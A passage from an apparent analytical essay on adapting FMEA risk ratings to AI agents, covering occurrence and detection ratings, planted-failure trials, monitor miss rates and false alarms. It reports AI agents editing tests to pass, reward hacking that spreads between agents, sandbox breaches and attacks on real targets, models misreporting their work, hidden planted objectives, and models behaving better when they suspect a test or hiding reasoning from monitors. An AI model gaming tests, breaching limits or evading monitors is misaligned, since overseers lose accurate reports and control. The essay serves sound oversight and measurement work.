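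The drawback is that any difference in severity outweighs every difference in the other ratings. Hartwell, a reader who commented on Wheeler's article, asked whether 799 or 811 was really the higher risk. The code ranks 811 higher, even though that failure almost never happens and existing checks would almost certainly catch it. Failure 799 is one step less severe, but it is very common and very hard to detect.

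The American and German car industries tried a compromise in their 2019 handbook, replacing the RPN with a lookup table, which Barsalou (2022) describes in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. A team looks up its three ratings to get an action priority of high, medium or low. Severity has the most influence on the priority and detection the least. The team must act on a high priority or write down why the present controls are enough. It should do one or the other for a medium priority, and need do neither for a low one.

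| Severity, occurrence, detection | RPN | Sum | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2 | 100 | 17 | High |
| 2, 10, 5 | 100 | 17 | Medium |
| 5, 2, 10 | 100 | 17 | Low |
| 5, 5, 5 | 125 | 15 | Low |
| 10, 2, 2 | 40 | 14 | Low |
| 2, 5, 5 | 50 | 12 | Low |
| 10, 1, 10 | 100 | 21 | Low |
| 7, 4, 3 (the coding agent's edited test) | 84 | 14 | Medium |

The table separates three failures that the RPN treats as equal, and it puts 10, 5, 2 well above 5, 5, 5. But it gives the deleted medication records (10, 2, 2) the same priority as the confusing file names (2, 5, 5), so a hospital would still need a rule that somebody looks at every failure of severity 9 or 10. The failure rated 10, 1, 10 could kill someone and nobody would notice it coming, yet it gets a low priority, as does every failure with an occurrence of 1. That is sensible if a mechanical guard makes the failure practically impossible,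 but not if the 1 is a guess.

Barsalou generated 10,000 combinations of ratings and found that 3,199 had a high priority, while 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, a common threshold for action. A company that acted only on high priorities would have 38% fewer rows to deal with. If it also acted on medium priorities, it would have no fewer rows. The comparison does not show whether the remaining rows are the right ones to act on. Real ratings are also not spread evenly over all combinations, as Barsalou acknowledges.

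The table involves no multiplication, so it doesn't matter what numbers the levels have, but its priorities depend on the definitions the committee had in mind when it wrote the table. Schmitt and colleagues had to write new criteria for all three ratings when they applied FMEA to machine learning. A team that uses such criteria can't assume that the car industry's priorities still fit, and would have to reassess each combination of ratings.

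Franceschini and Galetto instead used only the highest and lowest ratings. In the simplest version, a failure's priority is its lowest rating, so a failure rated 5, 5, 5 gets a priority of 5, while one rated 10, 5, 2 gets only 2. The team can correct this by declaring severity more important than detection. But the method assumes that level 5 means the same degree of danger on every scale, and ranks don't justify that assumption any more than they justify multiplication.

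### Numbers that can be multiplied

Engineers can meaningfully multiply failure rates and probabilities because both have a true zero and equal steps. The criticality number in *MIL-STD-1629A* is such a product, starting from a part's failure rate. Engineers keep severity out of the product by calculating a separate number for each severity category, then plot failures on a grid of severity against criticality. The most urgent failures are towards the corner where both are high.

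This repair needs the most data. The standard refers engineers to a handbook of failure rates for electronic parts. Even then, the analyst has to judge the probability that a failure leads to the loss, and "possible loss" covers any value up to 0.10. The standard therefore cautions that criticality numbers should serve only as "indicators of relative priorities".

An AI agent has no catalogue of parts, but a company can count its failures per task and make a similar calculation:

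expected failures that reach customers = tasks × P(failure in a task) × P(nobody catches it, given a failure)

If the coding agent edits a test in 4 of every 1,000 tasks and reviewers miss one edit in ten, about four edited tests will reach customers in every 10,000 tasks. The share of edits that reviewers miss is itself hard to estimate.

Flaig (2015), in *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, also wants to replace severity with the cost of a failure, and suggests this formula:

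economic risk = cost × probability / (11 − detection rating)

Flaig argues that this eliminates the bad mathematics because cost and probability are real quantities, but the detection rating is still a rank. Improving it from 10 to 9 halves the calculated risk, while improving it from 2 to 1 lowers the risk by only a tenth, and the definitions of those levels justify neither figure. The company would do better to use the probability that nobody catches the failure.

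Even with real quantities throughout, the ranking depends on how well the company knows the rates of its rarest failures. Suppose each edited test that reaches customers costs $2,000, so the four cost $8,000, and a database deletion by the agent would cost $500,000. If the agent deletes a database once in 100,000 tasks, the expected cost over 10,000 tasks is $50,000, and the deletion should come first. If it does so once in a million, the expected cost is $5,000, and the edited tests should come first. A company that has watched 10,000 tasks without a deletion can't tell which rate is right.

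### Is a rough ranking good enough?

Levinson, another reader of Wheeler's article, defended the RPN as "an aid to engineering judgment and not a substitute for it", and wrote that a competent team deals with any threat to human life whatever its RPN. Venes, a third reader, was more worried that teams argue about scores when they have not properly defined the failure. Wheeler would not accept any use of the RPN, but agreed that doing an FMEA before production, when there are no data, could show whether a team had overlooked something. Ciani and colleagues think the RPN is still suitable in many real cases, because every alternative they compared has its own drawbacks.

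This defence is reasonable for a team that uses the RPN to decide what to discuss first. A failure rated 9, 8, 9 will be near the top under any sensible rule, and anyone discussing a row will see its severity as well as its RPN. But the defence doesn't cover fixed thresholds. Barsalou notes that some customers require action on every row above a certain RPN, although experts advise against it. With a threshold of 100, a supplier would have to act on a failure rated 5, 5, 5 but could ignore one rated 10, 3, 3.

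The size of a change in RPN can't be interpreted either. Making the test files read-only halved the RPN for edited tests. Only the occurrence rating changed, so the risk from edited tests did fall, but we can't conclude that it fell by half.

### A rating for one version of a model

All these repairs still require an occurrence rating or a failure rate. A reader of Flaig's article wrote that when nobody knows how often a new system fails, teams without experience of something similar tend to give every row a high occurrence rating, and the FMEA no longer helps them set priorities. Companies that use AI agents face this problem again whenever the model changes.

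Anthropic's tests in November 2026 show how large the change can be. The company placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. On an occurrence scale where each step doubles the frequency, the rating falls by between three and four points. AISI had been testing Mythos 5 only four months earlier. A company that had kept its old rating would have greatly overestimated how often this failure occurs, and it could underestimate a failure after a less successful round of training.

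A worksheet should record which product the team rated, because the safeguards around a model matter too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

It should also record what the team counted. The 3.1% is a share of test scenarios in an environment that made misconduct easy, so it doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 will misbehave in 3.1% of ordinary tasks. In September, Anthropic reported some misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which are single responses by a model. An agent may produce many responses in one task, so the share of tasks affected could be higher. If each task takes 50 responses, it could be up to 0.5%.

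Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much an occurrence rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a security test, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. It found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The first rate is more than 2,500 times the second, mainly because the wider search included so many transcripts of other kinds of work. The first rate is much more relevant to a company about to run a security test.

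### Agents that copy each other

An occurrence rating can also change when the model stays the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to alter the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent could be honest, by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making the test pass. Such cheating is almost the same failure as the one in the coding agent's worksheet.

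Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The share of its agents that cheated depended heavily on what they could see:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% (30 of 68) |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% (59 of 172) |
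| Six neighbours' code in a large network, at least one of them cheating | 44% |
| Six neighbours' code in a large network, none of them cheating | 2% |

The last two rows come from networks of 256 agents in which Vaid placed one agent that always cheated. They are weaker evidence of copying than they appear, because Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours, and more agents may have cheated on some problems than on others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in other experiments Vaid did control what the agents saw, and adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

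No single occurrence rating fits all these conditions. The edited test had a medium action priority because the worksheet put its occurrence at 4. In Wheeler's car example, a fault in one vehicle in three has an occurrence of 9. With that rating, the RPN becomes 7 × 9 × 3 = 189 and the action priority becomes high. The team could write a separate row for each setting, or calculate an average from how often each one arises:

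P(cheat) = P(cheating neighbour) × 0.44 + P(no cheating neighbour) × 0.02

About 6% of agents will cheat if a tenth have a cheating neighbour, and 23% will if half do. But the share with a cheating neighbour rises as more agents cheat, so an average from a week with little cheating could soon be out of date. On the first problem, cheating in Vaid's networks rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

Copying also connects occurrence and detection, which the RPN treats as separate. Flaig objected in 2015 that the factors are not independent, giving the example of a deep scratch, which is both more severe and easier to detect than a light one. When agents share their work, poor detection can increase occurrence, because a check that misses a cheat labels it as accepted and other agents then copy it. A better check would catch more cheats and leave fewer accepted ones to copy, so a team that updated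 only the detection rating would understate the benefit. However, the reviewer's rejections show that catching a cheat is not enough to stop the copying. Warnings from honest agents helped more when nobody had labelled the cheat as accepted. In one such experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Responses also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. By the 3/*p* rule, 84 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3.6%, even on the same kind of task. They therefore don't justify an occurrence of 1, which would give the row a low action priority whatever its severity. A team using this model would do better to write "0 of 84" in the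 worksheet, with the model, the task and what the agent could see, and to repeat the trials when any of these changes.

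## Can detection be rated for an AI agent?

A company can estimate how often its agent fails by counting the failures it knows about, but it cannot rate detection that way because the rating depends on the failures its checks missed. Someone has to know about those failures independently of the checks, usually by planting failures and counting how many the checks catch. With an AI agent, this works well for some failures and hardly at all for others, depending largely on when the company needs to catch them.

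### Before release, in time or afterwards

A factory has to catch a bad seal before the product leaves the building. An agent goes on acting after its release, so a company has later chances too. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profit organisations and universities about how oversight might change. They distinguish auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation, and investigating incidents afterwards. A detection rating for the coding agent's edited test could refer to any of these:

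| When | Question | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Do tests of a new version reveal that it sometimes edits tests? | Retrain or restrict the agent |
| In time | Does a reviewer or monitor notice the edit before the code goes live? | Reject the change |
| Afterwards | Does anybody later discover that a live program passed only because of an edit? | Repair the program and compensate customers |

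The answers can differ widely. Suppose the agent edits a test in 4 of every 1,000 tasks. If the company tries a new version on 100 tasks before release, there is a 67% chance (0.996¹⁰⁰) that the agent won't edit a test in any of them. A reviewer who looks at every change might miss only 10% of the edits, and a search of the complete change history might find nearly all of them, but months late. The 3 in the worksheet was the reviewer's rating and would be badly wrong for the 100-task trial before release.

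UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after agents attacked real targets in July. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes made since then, including monitoring evaluations while they run. Records that an analyst reads the next day are enough for an incident report, but they do not protect a stranger whose project an agent is attacking.

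The same distinction matters for claims about AI monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test claims about the companies' monitors, such as the claim that the monitors would detect a rogue agent. The proposal deliberately leaves out containment, so a company could pass the test of that claim and still learn about the agent too late to stop it.

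### A probability for each rating

Mercolli and colleagues rated detection on a scale that Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine published in 2016. The scale bases each rating on the probability that a failure goes undetected, which ranges from below 1 in 10,000 at the best end to above 1 in 5 at the worst. This improves on definitions such as "a high probability that tests will catch it", because somebody can check whether a rating is right.

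The two ends differ by a factor of 2,000, yet a rating of 10 covers both a check that misses a quarter of failures and one that misses them all. Mercolli and colleagues gave their unstable model a 10 as a worst-case assumption. They describe the ratings as often subjective and warn readers not to reuse their figures. To avoid bias, they also ignored existing checks in the first round of the analysis, whereas a factory team counts them from the start. A 10 therefore means different things in the hospital and the factory, and a worksheet should list the checks its rating includes.

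A measured miss rate is sound only if the team has clearly defined the failure and tried the check on representative examples of it. The system must also stay the same after the trials and behave the same way whether or not somebody is inspecting it. If there are several checks, the team also has to know how often they miss the same failures.

Engineers can come close to this with electronics. Since the late 1980s, some of them have gone through safety devices component by component, working out which failure modes the built-in diagnostics would detect. They take failure rates from databases calibrated with field records, then calculate:

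diagnostic coverage = rate of failures that the diagnostics detect / rate of all failures

If a pressure sensor fails 500 times per billion hours, and its diagnostics detect the failure modes behind 450 of those failures, the coverage is 90%. This figure depends on long experience of how such components fail. An agent's developers have no comparable data, so they would have to measure the coverage of each check directly.

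### Deciding what counts as a failure

In the July test, Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions only if they affected real people or organisations. Suppose an agent attacks a real target whose server happens to be offline, and the monitor fails to notice. A company using this definition would not count that as a miss, because nobody was affected. Counting attempts would be a better way to rate a monitor.

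Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat an attack as important evidence even if the model's output claims that the target is simulated, as Mythos 5's often did. Otherwise, a company could lower its miss rate by accepting such claims.

Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and count it as a success when an agent realises that its reasoning is incomplete and asks a person for help. Suppose that in 100 tasks an agent gives 90 correct answers, six of them after invalid reasoning, asks for help seven times and gives three wrong answers. A company that checks only whether the agent gave the correct answer would count ten failures, and one that follows Pan and colleagues would count nine. Only the three wrong answers are failures under both definitions, so a monitor could detect most of the failures under one definition and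 miss most of those under the other.

Reviewers also have to apply the definition correctly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks where it could cheat. Automatic graders marked a few solutions as cheating. peralice skimmed these solutions, found the model's account believable and suspected that the graders were wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. A hurried reviewer would have recorded these correct detections as false alarms.

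### Planting enough failures

A company can rate how well reviewers catch edited tests by altering a test in some ordinary changes and counting how many of those changes the reviewers catch. If they catch all *n*, the miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, by the same rule as for failures that have not yet occurred.

The number of trials rises quickly as the target becomes stricter. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each planted failure, the work looks like this:

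| Miss rate to rule out | Planted failures, all caught | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | 15 | 1¼ hours |
| Above 10% | 30 | 2½ hours |
| Above 1% | 300 | 25 hours |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| Above 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

A company can therefore show in an afternoon that its reviewers deserve better than the worst rating on the clinical scale. Showing that they deserve the best rating would take more than a year of full-time work, and a single miss would raise the number of planted failures needed to about 47,000. An automatic monitor could check 30,000 cases quickly, but the company would still have to write them. If the company made 30,000 copies of one edit and changed only the file names, it would learn little more than from the first few copies.

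The reviewing times also assume that reviewers see only planted failures, which would soon make them suspicious. In normal work, they see an edited test in 4 of every 1,000 changes and may be less alert. At that rate, reviewers would have to check 75,000 changes to encounter 300 planted failures. Most companies would plant failures at a higher rate and accept that the result probably overstates how well reviewers detect them.

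The planted failures have to resemble the real ones too. Suppose reviewers miss 1% of edits that rewrite a whole test and 60% of edits that change one number. If the company plants only the first kind, it will measure a miss rate of 1%. If the agent's real edits are split evenly between the two kinds, the true rate is 30.5%. The company can make its trials more realistic by planting real edits from the agent's history, but that history includes only the edits somebody found.

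### Blind audits of planted objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried something similar with a whole model. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the kind of automatic scoring that developers use in training, then gave it to four teams that did not know its hidden objective. Three teams identified the objective, using the model's behaviour, internal activity and training data.

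This result is encouraging because it shows that auditors can find an objective that nobody has described to them, but it is weak evidence for a rating. With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of success runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so we can't tell from this result how they would have done with another objective. That model did have something to find, so the experiment could not measure how often auditors raise false alarms about harmless models.

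Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too readily to users, opposing AI regulation, or being secretly loyal to a country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. An AI agent investigates each model with tools that the researchers can vary, so they can repeat an audit far more often than human teams could. The most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation.

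The audits' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Training the models further not to confess made the audits harder still. An audit method could therefore deserve a good rating for a behaviour learned one way and a poor rating for the same behaviour learned another way. When training produces a fault by accident, nobody has chosen how the model learns it, so a company does not know which of these results applies.

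The number of behaviours also limits what such a test can prove. Fifty-six models sound like a lot, but if the question is how many *kinds* of behaviour an audit would miss, the sample is 14. For small samples, 3/*n* is too rough, and the exact upper bound *q* on the miss rate is:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 14, this gives 19%. Even an auditor who found all 14 behaviours in the collection would only just rule out the worst rating on the clinical scale, and only if those behaviours were a fair sample of the ones that training produces by accident.

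### When the system changes

A detection rating applies only to the combination of agent and check that was measured. If a company replaces the model but keeps its reviewers, it has to measure detection again, because that rating, like the occurrence rating, was based on the old model.

Some agents are inconsistent even without a new version. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and measured, among other things, whether they got the same result each time. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency *p*, its consistency on that task is:

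consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times out of ten scores only 0.64. Across 15 models and two sets of tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They also measured whether an agent takes similar steps each time, because compliance is harder to audit when the steps vary. Knowing how an agent usually fails helps a reviewer less if it fails differently on the next run.

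New versions can also affect how well one kind of monitor works. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans. Such a monitor works best when the written reasoning contains the important steps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

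*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in AISI's pre-release tests. Many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A company that rated its monitor on last year's model is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how well it works on this year's. Electronics engineers can usually assume that new evidence will make an old estimate more precise, but for AI agents, detection itself has been getting harder.

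### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, correct or not, that somebody is testing it. In pre-release tests of Mythos 5.2, UK AISI found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

The figure does not show that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audits. In these audits, an investigator used readouts of the model's internal activity, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the readouts showed awareness of a test. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect that awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos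 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic's wording leaves the extent of the awareness unclear, and that the company hardly estimates how it changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. For a detection rating, that is the information that matters. If a model suspects a test and acts exactly as it would have anyway, the test is still valid.

peralice tried to measure the effect in a test environment designed to tempt models into cheating. With one added line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, "very tentative", and the comparison used only one environment.

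If the effect is real, it matters a great deal for testing before release. Suppose a company runs five test sessions and would recognise cheating whenever it occurred. If the agent cheats in 34% of sessions, the company has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. At 7%, the chance is 30%. The graders are equally good in both cases, but the failure is much less likely to occur during the tests in the second. The company also cannot correct its results by multiplying them by 34/7, because the 34% also comes from a test, and the rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower.

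Test awareness does not always improve a model's behavior. In July, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated in its reasoning and continued the attack. A test could therefore exaggerate some failures and hide others, and a company would need to measure the effect on each failure to know which.

Checks that work in time are less exposed to this problem because a company can rate them without involving the agent. It can take recorded actions, alter some of them, and pass them all to a reviewer or monitor as if they were new. A monitor that is itself a language model may also recognise a test, so the company should mix the altered actions into the monitor's normal work.

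### Monitors that read internal activity

Another response is to inspect the model's internal activity as well as what it writes. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies such methods. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

It is unclear what would count as a correct reading when rating these monitors. If a monitor reports that the agent knew it was cheating, nobody has an independent record to check that against. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using models with planted objectives, since they know what they put in. A company can more simply rate the monitor against the agent's actions. It can collect sessions in which the agent edited a test and sessions in which it repaired the code, then measure how often the monitor raised an alarm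 before the edit. That would give an ordinary miss rate, but it would not show whether the monitor's explanation was correct.

Monitors of an agent's internal activity could be most valuable when used alongside monitors that read its text. A failure that leaves no trace in the written reasoning may still be visible in the internal activity, so the two kinds of monitor might miss different failures. A second monitor helps more when it catches failures that the first misses.

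### Two checks that miss the same failures

Suppose a reviewer and a monitor each miss 10% of edited tests. The share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(reviewer misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the reviewer missed)

If the two are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, gets through. If the monitor misses exactly the edits that the reviewer misses, 10% gets through, and the company gains nothing from the monitor it paid for. If the monitor misses half of those edits, 5% gets through. The company cannot tell which figure applies from the two separate miss rates alone.

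Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of AI agents without evidence that the agents fail independently, and they cite experiments in which agents based on the same model often failed together. Companies have often used the same model for an agent and the monitor that checks it. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and developers often build them from their own internal models.

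A company can measure the dependence between the two checks by running both on the same planted failures. With 1,000 edited tests, each check would miss about 100, and both would miss about ten of the same ones if the checks were independent. If both miss the same 60, the combined miss rate is 6% rather than 1%. This takes little extra work if the company is already planting failures, so it has little reason to assume independence.

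monika_j and Hobbhahn also separate how well a monitor works from how widely a company uses it. If a monitor covers a share *c* of the agent's work and misses a share *m* of the failures there, then:

overall miss rate = (1 − *c*) + *c* × *m*

If the monitor covers 95% of the work and misses 1% of the failures there, the overall miss rate is almost 6%, assuming that failures are equally common everywhere. Most of those misses come from the uncovered 5%, so extending the monitor to the remaining work would help this company far more than improving it where it already runs.

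### A thousand false alarms

The detection rating leaves out false alarms, which matter little when an inspector can measure a suspicious part again in a minute. False alarms matter more for agents, because serious failures are rare and a company may run very many sessions.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad sessions and raises a false alarm in 1% of good ones. If ten of 100,000 sessions are bad, it raises nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At ten minutes per alarm, investigating them all takes about 168 hours.

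People who have dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real one. If they wrongly reject three of the nine true alarms, the company catches only six of the ten bad sessions. The monitor and its reviewers together then miss 40% of bad sessions, though the monitor alone misses 10%. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

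A trial can easily hide this. If the company tests the monitor on 100 bad sessions and 100 good ones, it will get about 90 true alarms and one false alarm, so nearly every alarm will be correct. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the burden of false alarms alongside missed high-severity actions. A worksheet could give both figures, along with the number of alarms that staff can investigate in a week.

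A high false alarm rate is less of a problem if the response to each alarm causes little disruption. A thousand false alarms are acceptable if each one only triggers extra logging, but not if each one stops the agent and wakes an engineer.

### Failures that nobody has listed

The company cannot make any of these measurements for a failure that nobody has thought of, because it would not know what to plant. A cautious team might give all such failures a detection rating of 10. But if every row has the same detection rating, detection no longer affects the RPN ranking, which then depends only on severity and a guess at occurrence.

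Records do not solve this, because they contain only failures that a person or monitor has recognised. In the test with planted accounting errors, the monitors could not distinguish the faulty bundles from the clean ones.

A general check can catch a failure that nobody has named if it looks for actions outside the agent's authority rather than for particular mistakes. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists broad categories of behaviour that effective monitoring can detect, including mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. Pan and colleagues recommend comparing an action's target and purpose with the authorised task instead of looking for suspicious commands. They report that fixed rules combined with a monitor for whole sequences of actions can support rapid rollback, although diagnosing the type and location of a fault remains difficult. Rollback can go ahead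 before that diagnosis is made.

The reply is strongest for fixed rules. A program that blocks connections to any address outside an approved list will stop both a stolen customer file and a message to a stranger's project. The company can rate the program by attempting many kinds of forbidden connections, and because it is conventional software, an engineer can also read the code. The miss rate should not depend on why the agent tried to connect, so the company can test the program without knowing in advance how the agent will fail.

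As with permissions, the reply is weaker for harm the agent can do within its authority, such as committing code that works only for the tested inputs. UK AISI acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

A company could test how well a general monitor catches unexpected failures by hiding some known types of failure from the people who build it. Suppose the company knows 20 types, tells the builders about 15, and plants failures of the other five types after the monitor is finished. If the monitor catches 90% of the failures of disclosed types and 50% of the failures of hidden types, the 50% figure is the better guide to unlisted failures. That figure is still uncertain because it comes from only five types. Even if the monitor caught all five, it could still miss up to 45% of types under the exact 95% confidence bound.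 The hidden types are also probably easier to catch than types nobody has imagined, because somebody at the company had already thought of them.

### A rate, a range and an expiry date

Since a team can test boundaries and effects more easily than individual causes, it could rate detection for each class of effect. It could also replace the single digit with the measured rate, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it holds. For the coding agent, the illustrative entries might be:

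| Effect | Check | Missed in trials | 95% range | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaves the company | Block on unapproved addresses | 0 of 300 | 0–1% | The tools or network rules change |
| The customers' version changes without approval | Permission gate | 0 of 100 | 0–3% | The permissions change |
| A fault reaches customers behind a passing test | Developer's review | 20 of 100 | 13–29% | The model changes, or three months pass |

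The ranges keep the team from reading too much into a few trials. On the clinical scale, the last row could be a 10 or a better rating, because its range includes 20%. The team can also use the range in later calculations. If the agent produces ten such faults in every 1,000 tasks, between 1.3 and 2.9 of them will reach customers. If the company would respond the same way to either figure, it does not need more trials.

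A broad class can hide differences in how often reviewers miss the faults within it. The 100 planted faults in the last row might consist of 60 edited tests, of which reviewers missed six, and 40 programs that work only for the tested inputs, of which they missed 14. The miss rates are then 10% and 35%, and the combined rate of 20% is correct only while the agent produces the two faults in a 60:40 ratio. A team should split a class when it knows that a check catches some faults in the class much more often than others.

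A single detection rate for the whole agent would be far worse, because averaging can hide rare catastrophic harm. If a company catches 99 badly named files and misses one deleted database, its overall miss rate is 1%. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their average reliability score for the same reason.

When a new model makes the detection rating expire, the company can run a short check to decide whether to repeat the full measurement. Suppose reviewers missed 5% of edited tests with the old version. The company can plant 30 edits based on what the new version does and repeat the full measurement if reviewers miss five or more. Checking the 30 edits would take a reviewer two and a half hours at the earlier pace. If the miss rate has risen to 30%, this rule will trigger a repeat 97% of the time. If the rate is still 5%, it will trigger an unnecessary repeat less than 2% of the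 time. The check would usually miss a smaller increase, such as a rise to 10%.

### Time to detect and reverse

For failures that do damage gradually, a company could record time instead. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring how long it takes to detect and recover from a failure, and how often rollback succeeds. If damage accumulates steadily, then:

damage = damage per hour × (hours to detect + hours to reverse)

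Suppose a faulty commit makes the invoice program overcharge customers by $300 an hour. If the company takes four hours to notice and one hour to restore the old version, the damage is $1,500. Detecting it in two hours would reduce the damage to $900. A detection rating would record both cases only as failures that the company caught. Hours and dollars also have a true zero, so the company can multiply them without the problems that come from multiplying ratings.

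Average detection times can mislead, because a company can calculate them only from failures it has found. If it found nine failures after two hours each, and a tenth has been running unnoticed for 90 days, it would calculate an average of two hours. The true average is already 218 hours and rising. A better measure is the share of planted failures that staff find within a fixed limit, such as one hour, because it also counts the failures they miss.

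This measure suits the invoice program well, but it doesn't suit some other failures, such as a leak of customer records. Nobody can take back leaked records, so finding the leak within an hour may be little better than finding it within a week. For that row, the company should record the share of attempts that the block stops before any records leave.
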